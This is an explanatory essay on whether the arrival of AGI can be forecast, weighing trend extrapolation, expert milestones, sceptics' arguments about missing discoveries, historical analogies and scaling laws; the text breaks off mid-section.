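# Can the arrival of artificial general intelligence be forecast? The arguments for and against treating AGI timelines as speculation

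## What the claim says and what an AGI forecast predicts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across roughly all cognitive work. Researchers, companies and governments try to forecast when it will arrive. These forecasts, called timelines, give either one date or probabilities spread over many dates. Timelines differ a good deal. In November 2026 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave 2040 as his median date for full automation (Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Superintelligence means AI much better than the best people at virtually every cognitive task.

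Some people hold that any date for AGI is speculation, because the remaining steps are unknown and nobody can schedule an unknown step. Others answer that measured trends in computing power, AI capabilities and the speed of research provide enough information for near-term forecasts. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they have different kinds of forecast, or different events, in mind.

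### Three ways of forecasting a technology

An engineering forecast is a schedule. The forecaster lists the steps of a project, estimates how long each will take and adds up the times. A builder who promises a house in ten months works this way. The foundations, walls, roof and wiring come in a known order, and the builder has done each before.

Trend extrapolation doesn't need such a list. A parent who marks a child's height on a door frame every birthday can guess next year's height without knowing how bones grow. The guess is usually good, but it goes badly wrong in the late teens, when growth stops and nothing in the earlier marks showed that it would.

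A mechanic's estimate of how much longer an old engine will run is an example of expert judgement. The mechanic may base it only on memory of many engines, without a schedule or chart.

No one has an engineering forecast for AGI, because no one has the list of steps needed to build it. Published timelines are made by extending trends, collecting opinions, or both. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, compares surveys of experts, prediction markets, extrapolations of measured capability, and models that project compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Kokotajlo belongs, includes a very simple extrapolation. Leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year,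 and that figure was growing about 4.1-fold annually. If that growth continued, they would be earning $100 trillion a year, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group gives this extrapolation some weight but grants that there is something silly about it, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off.

Even forecasts calculated with a model depend partly on judgement. Eli Lifland, another member of the group, used its main model to estimate when coding would be automated and got a median of late 2030. He then moved the median to mid-2032 by hand, mostly to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

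### Two meanings of "linear"

Critics and forecasters use the word "linear" in different senses. A critic who says that AGI is not a linear project usually means that it is not a sequence of known steps. A forecaster who makes a linear extrapolation means that the points on a chart lie along a straight line, and extends that line. Both can be right, because the points may lie along a straight line even if nobody can name the inventions that will produce the next one.

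A straight line on an AI chart usually represents exponential growth, which would curve sharply upward on an ordinary scale. The line is straight because the vertical axis tends to be logarithmic, so each equal step upward multiplies the quantity by the same factor. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a stated success rate, counted in the time a skilled person needs for it. According to Hastings-Woodhouse's *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, that length had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, a time horizon of one hour would grow to two hours after seven months and four hours after fourteen. Reaching a working month of about 160 hours would take a little more than seven doublings, or about four years and three months.

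The forecast date depends heavily on the slope. Hastings-Woodhouse gives a doubling time of four months for 2024 and 2025 alone, and at that rate the same distance takes about two and a half years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues more generally that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can shift dates greatly.

Readers also need to check the axis each time, because a straight line on a logarithmic axis represents exponential growth. The AI Futures Project calls it reasonable to "extrapolate that straight line" for a few more years, referring to METR's exponential trend. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear extrapolation of AI's "research taste" (skill at choosing research directions and experiments) and an exponential extrapolation of how much staff say AI speeds them up.

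### Four claims in one

The view that AGI dates are speculation packs together four statements, each of which needs its own evidence:

- AGI needs some ideas or methods that nobody yet has.
- The plausible dates for its arrival therefore spread over a wide range.
- Present trends do not measure how much distance is left.
- Confident near-term dates are unjustified.

The claims at the top of this list don't imply those at the bottom. Someone who has lost their keys doesn't know where they are and can't write down the steps that will lead to finding them. But if they have lost them fifty times and found them within a quarter of an hour each time, they can forecast rather well how long the search will take. Whether the arrival of missing ideas in AI can be forecast in the same way depends on how such ideas have turned up in the past and how large the missing ones are, not just on the fact that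 they are missing.

Kokotajlo accepts the statement about missing ideas but rejects the conclusion. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 forecast, he singled out two limitations of current systems as especially plausible: continual learning, the ability to go on learning from experience after training, and data efficiency, the ability to learn from as few examples as people need. He wrote that he would not be very surprised if progress so far covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level. He still expected early dates because he doubted that AI needs either ability to automate most AI research. Lessons pooled from many deployed systems, along with regular retraining, might compensate. He also expected the missing ideas to follow soon after research became much faster.

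A sceptic could reply to that argument that AI may be unable to automate research without the missing abilities, or that faster research may still take decades to find them. Either objection adds a premise about how hard the unknown steps are, and the sceptical conclusion would depend on that premise.

The statement about trends and distance is a separate claim. A forecaster can measure a trend in AI progress accurately without knowing how far away AGI is. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, makes this point in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* when it compares Lifland with Erdil. Someone with longer timelines may expect benchmark scores (results on standard tests of AI) to rise just as fast, but think they are a poorer proxy for progress towards human-level AI. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between the two men. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead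 (2026), who forecast early dates, concede part of the point in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They say it is unclear what time horizon would correspond to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would.

The wide range counts equally against confident near-term dates and confident late ones, and it is compatible with a substantial chance that AGI arrives soon. In December 2025, Kokotajlo himself gave a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

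### The milestones forecasters use

OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Sarma and colleagues point out that this leaves open which tasks qualify and how many count as "most". Surveys of researchers tend to ask instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which has been defined in two different ways. An older wording defines it as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A large 2023 survey of AI researchers defines it as unaided machines outperforming people at every possible task, which is a much higher bar.

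The 2023 survey also asked about full automation of labour, the point at which all human occupations become fully automatable. The median answer was 2116, compared with 2047 for HLMI, a wider gap than one might expect.

The AI Futures Project has largely given up the word AGI in its models and uses narrower milestones, which it defines by asking what a company would do:

- An Automated Coder is an AI for which a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.
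- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The AI Futures Project's model gives more exact tests for these. An Automated Coder, placed in a present-day AI company and given 5% of its compute, would have to be as productive as all the company's human coders working without AI. A SAR must pass that test and, with 1% of the compute, also match the research taste of a staff in which everyone is as skilled as the best researcher. A TED-AI, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, must be able to fully automate 95% of the jobs that people in the United States do remotely.

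An Automated Coder or a SAR need not be good at law or medicine, so a date for either is a date for AGI only if one also assumes that automated research will soon supply the remaining abilities. Mowshowitz accepts that assumption, and the AI Futures Project largely does too, but its members still give separate probabilities for SAR and TED-AI. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that, barring a deliberate slowdown, SAR was likely in 2027 and TED-AI had a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

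Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree, but by much less than their dates suggest. Kokotajlo's date of 2027 is for superintelligence, while Erdil's date of 2040 is for full automation. Patel also gives their answers to a shared question, whether an intelligence explosion (AI research speeding itself up) will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the probability above 50%, and Erdil puts it at around 20%.

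### Existence, deployment and economic effect

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three moments that "when AGI arrives" can refer to. First the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Later the company or its customers put it into widely used products and workflows. Later still it affects productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

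People disagree about how long the gaps will be. After American factories began to adopt electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across the sector. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sufficiently capable AI might also help with its own deployment, so Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the delays will be as long as before.

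Some definitions of AGI combine more than one stage. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts that a panel of experts made in April and May 2026. Their median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The definition required a system to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. The system also had to be commercially available and cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. An AI that met the performance standard would not count if it stayed inside a laboratory or cost ten times a lawyer's fee to run. The 2050 median is therefore not directly comparable with a date for SAR, which is an internal research tool rather than a product on the market.

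Other milestones concern only the last stage. Forecasters of "transformative AI" ask when AI will change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Someone could expect the capability soon but think that change is remote. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) treats the imminent arrival of superintelligence and the imminent transformation of society as separate claims. The argument from unknown steps applies most directly to when the capability will exist. Slow adoption is a different reason to expect late economic effects, and it would apply even if every technical step were known.

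### Median, mode and the long tail

Even with the milestone fixed, "the date" of a forecast can mean more than one thing. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the milestone has been reached. The mode is the single most likely date. Take an invented forecaster with these beliefs:

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
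|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 75% |
| 2036–2050 | 15% | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | |

The mode is 2028, because no other single year has as much as 20%. The 20% for 2031 to 2035 is spread over five years, an average of 4% each. The median falls in the middle of 2030. This forecaster can call 2028 the most likely year and also give a 70% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of it.

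A distribution of this shape is skewed, with the probability bunched early and a long tail after it. Lifland's December 2025 forecast for an Automated Coder was strongly skewed, with a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085. Projects produce such tails because a step can overrun by far more than it can finish early. Suppose a project has three independent steps that each take one year with a probability of two thirds and four years otherwise. Adding up the most likely times gives three years, but all three steps go quickly only about 30% of the time. The most likely total, which is also the median, is six years.

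Confusing the mode with the median has already distorted reporting on AGI. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project objects that when it published its new model in December 2025, the *Washington Post* compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. That made the postponement look like almost four years, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035.

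## The case that the remaining steps are unknown

Several people who think AGI needs undiscovered ideas helped build modern AI. Yann LeCun developed the convolutional neural networks used in image recognition. Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial, error and reward. Both have won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, and both have started companies to build a different kind of AI. They say that large language models (LLMs), which learn mainly by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, lack something essential, though neither says that AGI is impossible.

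People who make the strongest version of this argument accept that AI has improved quickly and will keep improving. 80,000 Hours (2025), a careers charity that takes AGI by 2030 seriously, reports that some researchers argue scaling (using more compute and data) has helped mostly in fields such as software engineering, where tasks are clearly defined and answers are often quick to check. An AI can already make an accurate medical diagnosis. But guiding a patient through six months of treatment, and adjusting it as the patient responds, is a different kind of work that an AI may never learn from more practice at diagnosis.

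### The argument from discovery

The philosopher Karl Popper made the general argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, at least as far as it depends on new knowledge. The second premise matters most. Anyone who could state today what a scientist will discover in 2035 would already have made the discovery. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates the point with a Stone Age forecaster who predicts the wheel, has to describe one to explain the prediction, and so invents it.

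The same problem rules out an engineering forecast for AGI. But Popper thought some predictions were still possible, such as economists' predictions of what would happen under stated conditions. His argument also concerns the content of discoveries, which a timeline doesn't need to specify, just as someone can estimate how long a search for lost keys will take without knowing where they are.

But the forecast about the keys rested on fifty earlier searches, while AI has had only a handful of advances as large as deep learning or the transformer, the 2017 network design behind almost all LLMs. Nobody knows how many more such advances AGI needs. Popper's argument therefore still allows forecasts, but the forecaster needs some evidence about how often such discoveries come and how many remain.

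### Disagreement about what counts as evidence

Sceptics add that the field has no agreed way to supply that evidence. Civil engineers agree on which load test would show a bridge to be unsafe, but AGI forecasters have few tests of that sort. Sarma and colleagues say the field lacks forecasts that have already come due, benchmarks that resist gaming, and outside checks on the most influential forecasting models. They note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Survey results are also unstable. The median date that AI researchers gave for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer between two surveys held a year apart, and changing how the question is framed can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

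Even a single test result can be hard to interpret. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the test, gives the model a score of 62.7% on a set of puzzle games. ARC Prize used its standard harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves. With OpenAI's own harness, the same model scored 99.9%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. How close this AI is to solving unfamiliar puzzles depends on whether the harness counts as part of it, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides.

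The lack of agreed tests weakens confident predictions of a late arrival as much as those of an early one. Sarma and colleagues still think that trends in compute and the regular improvement of models with scale provide some predictive information.

### Nuclear energy, flight and fusion

The history of technology offers well-known cases of experts misjudging an unknown step, and the errors run in both directions.

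In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If an atom that absorbed one neutron released two, each of those could split another atom, and the process would multiply. Szilard knew of no element that would behave this way, and he spent years looking for one. In December 1938, about five years after Rutherford's speech, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence in Berlin that neutrons split uranium. Once this unknown step had been found, the engineering took another four years, and a reactor was running in Chicago by the end of it.

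Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The two of them flew in December 1903. That October, the *New York Times* had suggested that a working flying machine might take between one million and ten million years. But optimists had also been wrong about flight for decades, and one of them, Samuel Langley, saw his machine fall into the Potomac River nine days before the Wrights succeeded.

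The optimists were wrong about fusion. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who presided over the 1955 United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Seventy years later, no power station ran on fusion. In 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had put into the fuel, but the lasers had drawn roughly a hundred times as much electricity from the grid as the reaction gave back. Fusion is perhaps the most useful of these cases for a sceptic about AGI, because physicists in 1955 already knew how fusion works and had seen it in the hydrogen bomb. The remaining work looked like engineering, but the hot gas proved unstable in ways they hadn't expected, so the remaining steps included some that they hadn't known about.

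These three cases can't show how often experts are wrong or by how much, because people remember them for how wrong the experts were. They do show that a leading expert's "not for decades" is weak evidence when the obstacle is a missing idea, and that an enthusiast's "within twenty years" is weak too.

### The missing parts and who names them

LeCun's candidate is a world model, a system that learns how the physical world behaves and what follows from an action. An AI would plan by using the model to predict the result of each possible action, then choosing the one that best serves its goal. He left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, and raised a reported $1 billion for a company, AMI, to build this. In a talk in Paris in July, he argued that LLMs handle sequences of symbols well but won't lead to real intelligence, and that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the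 largest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

The Chinese news report *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (IT之家, 2026) covers LeCun's most recent statement, made in Seoul in October. He said that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. He expects LLMs to excel at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, so the proofs that AI produced in 2026 don't refute him. Robots would be a better test of his view, and that test may come soon. Patel reports that even Erdil, whose dates are later than Kokotajlo's, expects that by 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed.

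Sutton thinks the missing part is continual learning, one of the two gaps Kokotajlo singled out. Companies train an LLM, fix its internal settings and then release it, so it doesn't learn lasting lessons from its work the way an employee does. "All learning is continual," Sutton says in Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, where he also estimates that LLMs amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. One obstacle is that a network tends to lose what it learned before when engineers train it on new material. Sutton thinks this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, is "totally curable".

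Sutton has a design, called OaK, in which an AI sets itself smaller problems, learns a skill for each and plans in large steps made of those skills. He can't build it yet, and he thinks AGI may take 5, 10 or even 20 years, according to a report on his July 2026 talk in Shanghai (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*). At the same event he told journalists that the industry's median estimate was 2040, and that AGI might arrive 10 years earlier or 20 years later (金, 2026, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*). Sutton is one of the best-known people who believe AGI still needs missing ideas, yet his range starts around 2030.

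The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects slower progress mainly because of the same gap. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) noted that companies are building practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He argued that this approach would have no future if AI labs were close to a system that learned as people do, because such a system could learn Excel on the job.

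Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, also named continual learning among the missing abilities, along with handling images and operating a computer reliably. In October 2025 he told Patel that AGI was still a decade away. "The problems are tractable, but they're still difficult," he said. His claim is milder than LeCun's, since he was describing a lot of hard but fairly familiar work that he guessed would take a decade.

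François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, cares most about abstraction, the ability to grasp a new rule from a few examples. In a 2019 paper he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so a system with many skills isn't intelligent if it needed enormous practice for each. In an early ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Chollet's company, Ndea, combines deep learning with program synthesis, a search for a short computer program that fits the examples. In 2026 he was still arguing that general intelligence may need a fundamentally different approach, according to the summary of Y Combinator's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, made a related complaint to Patel in November 2025, that models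 "generalize dramatically worse than people".

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks don't reason reliably. They may do well on problems like those they were trained on, then fail on a small variation or present false statements as fact. He wants to combine them with symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, which Marcus will lose if AI can do at least eight of ten demanding tasks by the end of 2027. Sceptics in this debate rarely set a date by which they could be proved wrong.

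These people disagree about which steps remain. Sutton agrees that an AI needs a model of the world, but he calls the industry's habit of building world models as low-level physics simulators "extremely narrow", as 胡 reports. He wants a model that can answer questions like "if I take this job, will I be happy?" Marcus and Chollet want symbolic rules or programs, while Sutton warns researchers against building in what people already know. At least some of these proposals are probably unnecessary, so the number of proposals doesn't measure the distance to AGI.

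The lists also consist mostly of abilities, and one discovery may supply several abilities or none. When OpenAI enlarged GPT-2 into GPT-3 in 2020, the larger model was much better at picking up a task from a few examples in its prompt, although its designers had added no part for this.

### The AAAI survey

Many other researchers share this doubt about scaling. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society in the field, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for the March 2025 report of its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. Of these, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

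That large majority was asked whether current methods are enough, not when other methods might arrive. Someone who thinks AGI needs scaling plus one new idea, and expects the idea in three years, should answer "unlikely", and so should someone who expects AGI in the next century. Kokotajlo's early dates show that a person can believe current methods are not enough and still expect AGI soon.

"Current AI approaches" also means something different each year. When AAAI published the report, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering was about six months old. A respondent might have counted that training method as scaling or as a new idea.

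### A calculation with missing discoveries

Even invented numbers can help show how late to expect AGI if discoveries are missing. Suppose AGI is equally likely to need zero, one, two or three more discoveries. The discoveries come one after another, each taking five years on average, and two years of engineering follow the last one.

Suppose also that the waits are exponentially distributed. The chance of success is then the same each year however long the search has already lasted, which suits a search with no visible progress. The chance of making a single discovery within *t* years is 1 − e^(−t/5), which is 18% after one year, 63% after five and 86% after ten.

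To find the chance that AGI has arrived by year *t*, take off the two years of engineering and measure the remaining time in units of the average wait, so that x = (t − 2)/5. The chance that all the missing discoveries have come is then:

- 1, if none is missing
- 1 − e^(−x), if one is missing
- 1 − e^(−x)(1 + x), if two are missing
- 1 − e^(−x)(1 + x + x²/2), if three are missing

The probability that AGI has arrived by any date from year two onwards is the average of these four numbers. It reaches 50% when x is about 1.03, so the median is roughly seven years, and it reaches 90% after about 21 years. A quarter of the probability falls at exactly two years, the case where nothing is missing and only the engineering remains.

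Changing the assumptions moves the dates a good deal:

| Assumptions | Median (years) | 90th percentile (years) |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 7.1 | 21.0 |
| Each wait averages 2.5 years instead of 5 | 4.6 | 11.5 |
| Researchers look for all the discoveries at the same time | 5.9 | 15.3 |
| At least one discovery is certainly missing | 10.1 | 23.1 |

In the original version, there is a 75% chance that current methods are insufficient. Someone who held those beliefs would agree with the majority in the AAAI survey but still expect AGI within about seven years, and would put the chance of it arriving within five years at 40%. Someone certain that at least one discovery is missing would still put that chance at 20%.

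The original version gives a median of 30 years only if each discovery takes about 27 years on average. Waits that long are possible. Researchers described backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, in the 1970s and 1980s, and it showed its full power in image recognition only in 2012. But anyone who assumes such long waits has to argue for them, because the long median depends on them.

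The numbers are made up, and the exercise can't show that AGI is seven years away. It also leaves out the possibility that ten discoveries are missing, or that one of them is beyond human researchers. Adding either possibility with a small probability would lengthen the tail much more than it moved the median.

### From "unknown" to "far off"

Not knowing the remaining steps widens the range of plausible dates at both ends. Rutherford didn't know about fission, so he should have been less sure of any date for it, including a distant one. Popper's argument should likewise make sceptics less sure that AGI won't come before 2045, since that is also a prediction about what researchers will and won't discover.

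The parts of a missing idea may also be known already. Before the transformer paper of 2017, many researchers had recognized the usefulness of attention, the mechanism that lets a network relate distant parts of a text. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, the transformer looked like an unknown step from outside but mostly combined known parts, and its timing was partly chance.

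Some named gaps have also narrowed through fairly ordinary work. The puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3 come with no rules or stated goal, so a player has to explore, remember and plan. One of OpenAI's models did badly on them at first. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company then let the model keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and turned on compaction, which condenses older material to make room for new. With these changes, the model completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. Its apparent inability to learn a new game had been due in part to losing access to its earlier reasoning.

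The winning score in the competition on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of grid puzzles, rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026 (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Faisal credits symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts itself while working on a new problem. Chollet and Marcus could fairly say that these methods are closer to what they had asked for than to plain scaling. Perhaps the sceptics were right that something was missing, and researchers supplied it within a year.

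Such results can prove only so much. Chollet designed the ARC tests so that AI systems short of AGI could pass them with some new work, and he never presented them as tests of AGI. Keeping notes during one game also doesn't show that a model can keep learning for years at a job.

Patel shortened his timeline for superintelligence without changing his mind about the gap between AI and people. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he said he expected it by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still says that AI lacks basic learning abilities and is worse than people at almost everything. He says the latest GPT model can solve a famous mathematical problem but can't be his video editor.

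Like Kokotajlo, he now expects automated research to find the missing ideas. He thinks this research suits AI because so much of it can be scored. A researcher can measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and keep whatever raises the score without a theory of learning. Methods developed for one problem also tend to work on others. Researchers invented the transformer to improve machine translation, and others later used it to generate images.

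Patel also cites a study he did with a student, Jerry Han, on progress between 2019 and 2026 in pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text. They found that better data accounted for more of the improvement than better network designs did, and that the data improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially. An AI might do this kind of steady technical work. Sutton would draw the opposite lesson, since he and his co-founder Khurram Javed consider synthetic data "a big mistake", according to Sequoia Capital.

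Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects that choosing what to measure is most of the work of making AGI. An AI can try to raise its score for "handles a client sensibly over six months", but somebody must first turn that vague aim into a score that can't easily be gamed. Patel answers that general measures, such as the speed of learning a new game, will do. This seems right only if those measures track the abilities that matter in ordinary jobs, and the ARC results give some reason to doubt that they do.

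Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that evidence that AI is speeding up AI research applies only to AI research. Many people with long timelines accept that AI may automate that work but expect a bottleneck afterwards, in fields where progress depends on data from outside the lab. An automated researcher can run a thousand training experiments in a week, but it can't get six months of results from a patient's treatment in less than six months. Tadepalli finds a bottleneck of this general kind plausible but doesn't claim to have settled the matter. This objection is stronger than simply saying that the remaining steps are unknown, because it explains why the waits for data might stay long even if the search for ideas becomes much faster.

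## The case that trends make near-term forecasts possible

Forecasters who extend trends argue that they don't need to know which steps remain before AGI. Progress in a technology is usually the sum of many small advances, and the total can be predictable even when the individual advances are not. For example, an insurer can forecast how many houses in a large city will burn down next year without knowing which ones.

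Suppose a field has 400 research projects, each with a one-in-ten chance of succeeding in a given year, and each success improves the technology by one unit. The field averages 40 units of progress a year, and about 19 years in 20 bring between 28 and 52. Now suppose the field has only four projects, each with the same chance of success, but each success brings 100 units. The average is still 40 units a year, but about two years in three bring no progress.

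Sceptics who think AGI depends on a few large discoveries see AI as something like the field with four projects, while people who extend trends think it is more like the field with 400. The trend argument also assumes that the projects succeed or fail more or less independently, since a recession that cut every research budget would slow all 400 at once.

### Computer chips and solar panels

In 1975 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. The prediction, known as Moore's law, roughly held for decades, although Moore couldn't have listed the inventions that would keep it going. Manufacturers replaced aluminium wiring with copper in the late 1990s, began building transistors as upright fins in the 2010s, and later learned to print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Chip companies planned their research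 around Moore's law, so the trend was partly a target they worked to meet.

Solar panels have a similar record. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 money, and 82 cents in 2013, according to *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015). From 1980 the price fell by about 10% a year on average. Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. If the price had kept falling by 10% a year, it would have reached about 26 cents by 2024. By then panels were selling for well under 20 cents in much of the world, so prices there had fallen faster than the simple trend implied.

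Some technologies have no such trend. The price of coal has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years without falling in the long run. Nuclear electricity, which appeared at about the same time as solar, became two or three times more expensive. Expert forecasts were also poor for nuclear power, underestimating American costs by a factor of about three for several decades.

### How fast forecast errors grow

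Farmer and Lafond tested how far ahead such trends are useful. They collected cost data on 66 technologies and kept the 53 that were clearly improving, which ranged from milk production to DNA sequencing. For each one, they started from a past year, extended the average trend of the previous five years, and compared the result with what happened. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, which looked up to 20 years ahead.

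Their model treats the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the cost moves by its usual trend plus a random shock, and the next year starts from wherever the last one ended. A forecast can then go wrong because shocks pile up, or because the forecaster has misjudged the trend itself, an error that gets worse with every year ahead. The variance of the forecast error grows roughly in proportion to

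t + t²/m

where *t* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of years of data. (The full formula also multiplies this by (m − 1)/(m − 3), because the forecaster has to estimate the size of the shocks too. This matters mainly when *m* is small.)

| Years ahead | t + t²/m with 5 years of data | t + t²/m with 20 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 30 | 15 |
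| 20 | 100 | 40 |

The typical error is proportional to the square root of these numbers. With five years of data, it is about nine times as large for a forecast 20 years ahead as for one made one year ahead.

The two terms are equal when *t* equals *m*, and beyond that point uncertainty about the trend matters more than the shocks. As a reasonable rule of thumb, a trend supports forecasts about as far ahead as its data go back. METR's time horizon data begin with models from 2019, so by this rule they might support forecasts into the early 2030s but provide very little evidence about 2050.

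The same method gives an error in years, the unit that matters for a timeline. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the price of a transistor fell by about 40% a year. With their 38 years of prices, a forecaster looking ten years ahead should expect a further fall of about 150-fold, with a typical error of a factor of 2.4 either way. At that rate of decline, an error of this size means prices would reach a given level less than two years early or late.

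Faster-improving technologies tend to have larger shocks. If AI time horizons behaved like the average technology in the study and a forecaster had seven yearly changes of data, a forecast of a date three years away would typically be off by about two years. The comparison is crude, because a time horizon isn't a price and has grown faster than anything in the sample. Farmer and Lafond also found that good years tend to follow good years, which makes errors somewhat larger than the simple formula gives. Still, the result suggests that a trend can support a forecast of "around 2029" but not "March 2029".

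Costs may fall with time or because manufacturers learn by producing more. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. Their errors were usually similar in size and direction. The two explanations are hard to separate when production grows steadily, and AI has the same problem because spending has risen year after year along with capability. If spending stopped growing, a forecast based on time could fail even if the relationship between spending and performance, which is the kind that scaling laws describe, still held.

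### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law relates a model's prediction error to what its developers put into it. In pre-training, a language model repeatedly assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or part of one. Its error, called the loss, is high when it gave little probability to the token that actually came next. Researchers at OpenAI showed in 2020 that the loss falls along a smooth curve as compute, data and model size grow, and a DeepMind team refined the result in 2022. In its simplest form the law is

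L(C) = E + k × C^(−a)

Here *L* is the loss and *C* is the training compute. *E* is a floor on the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers find *k* and *a* by training smaller models and fitting the curve to the results.

For example, the floor might be 1.7, the exponent *a* 0.15 and a model's loss 1.95, which is 0.25 above the floor. These values are close to those that DeepMind's formula gives for Chinchilla, the largest model in its 2022 study. Ten times as much compute would cut the gap from 0.25 to about 0.18, and a thousand times as much would cut it to about 0.09, for a loss of 1.79. The drop from 1.95 to 1.79 is equivalent to choosing among about six equally likely tokens instead of about seven. Differences this small have come with large gains in ability.

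The formula has passed at least one demanding test. OpenAI fitted a curve of this form to the losses of smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss.

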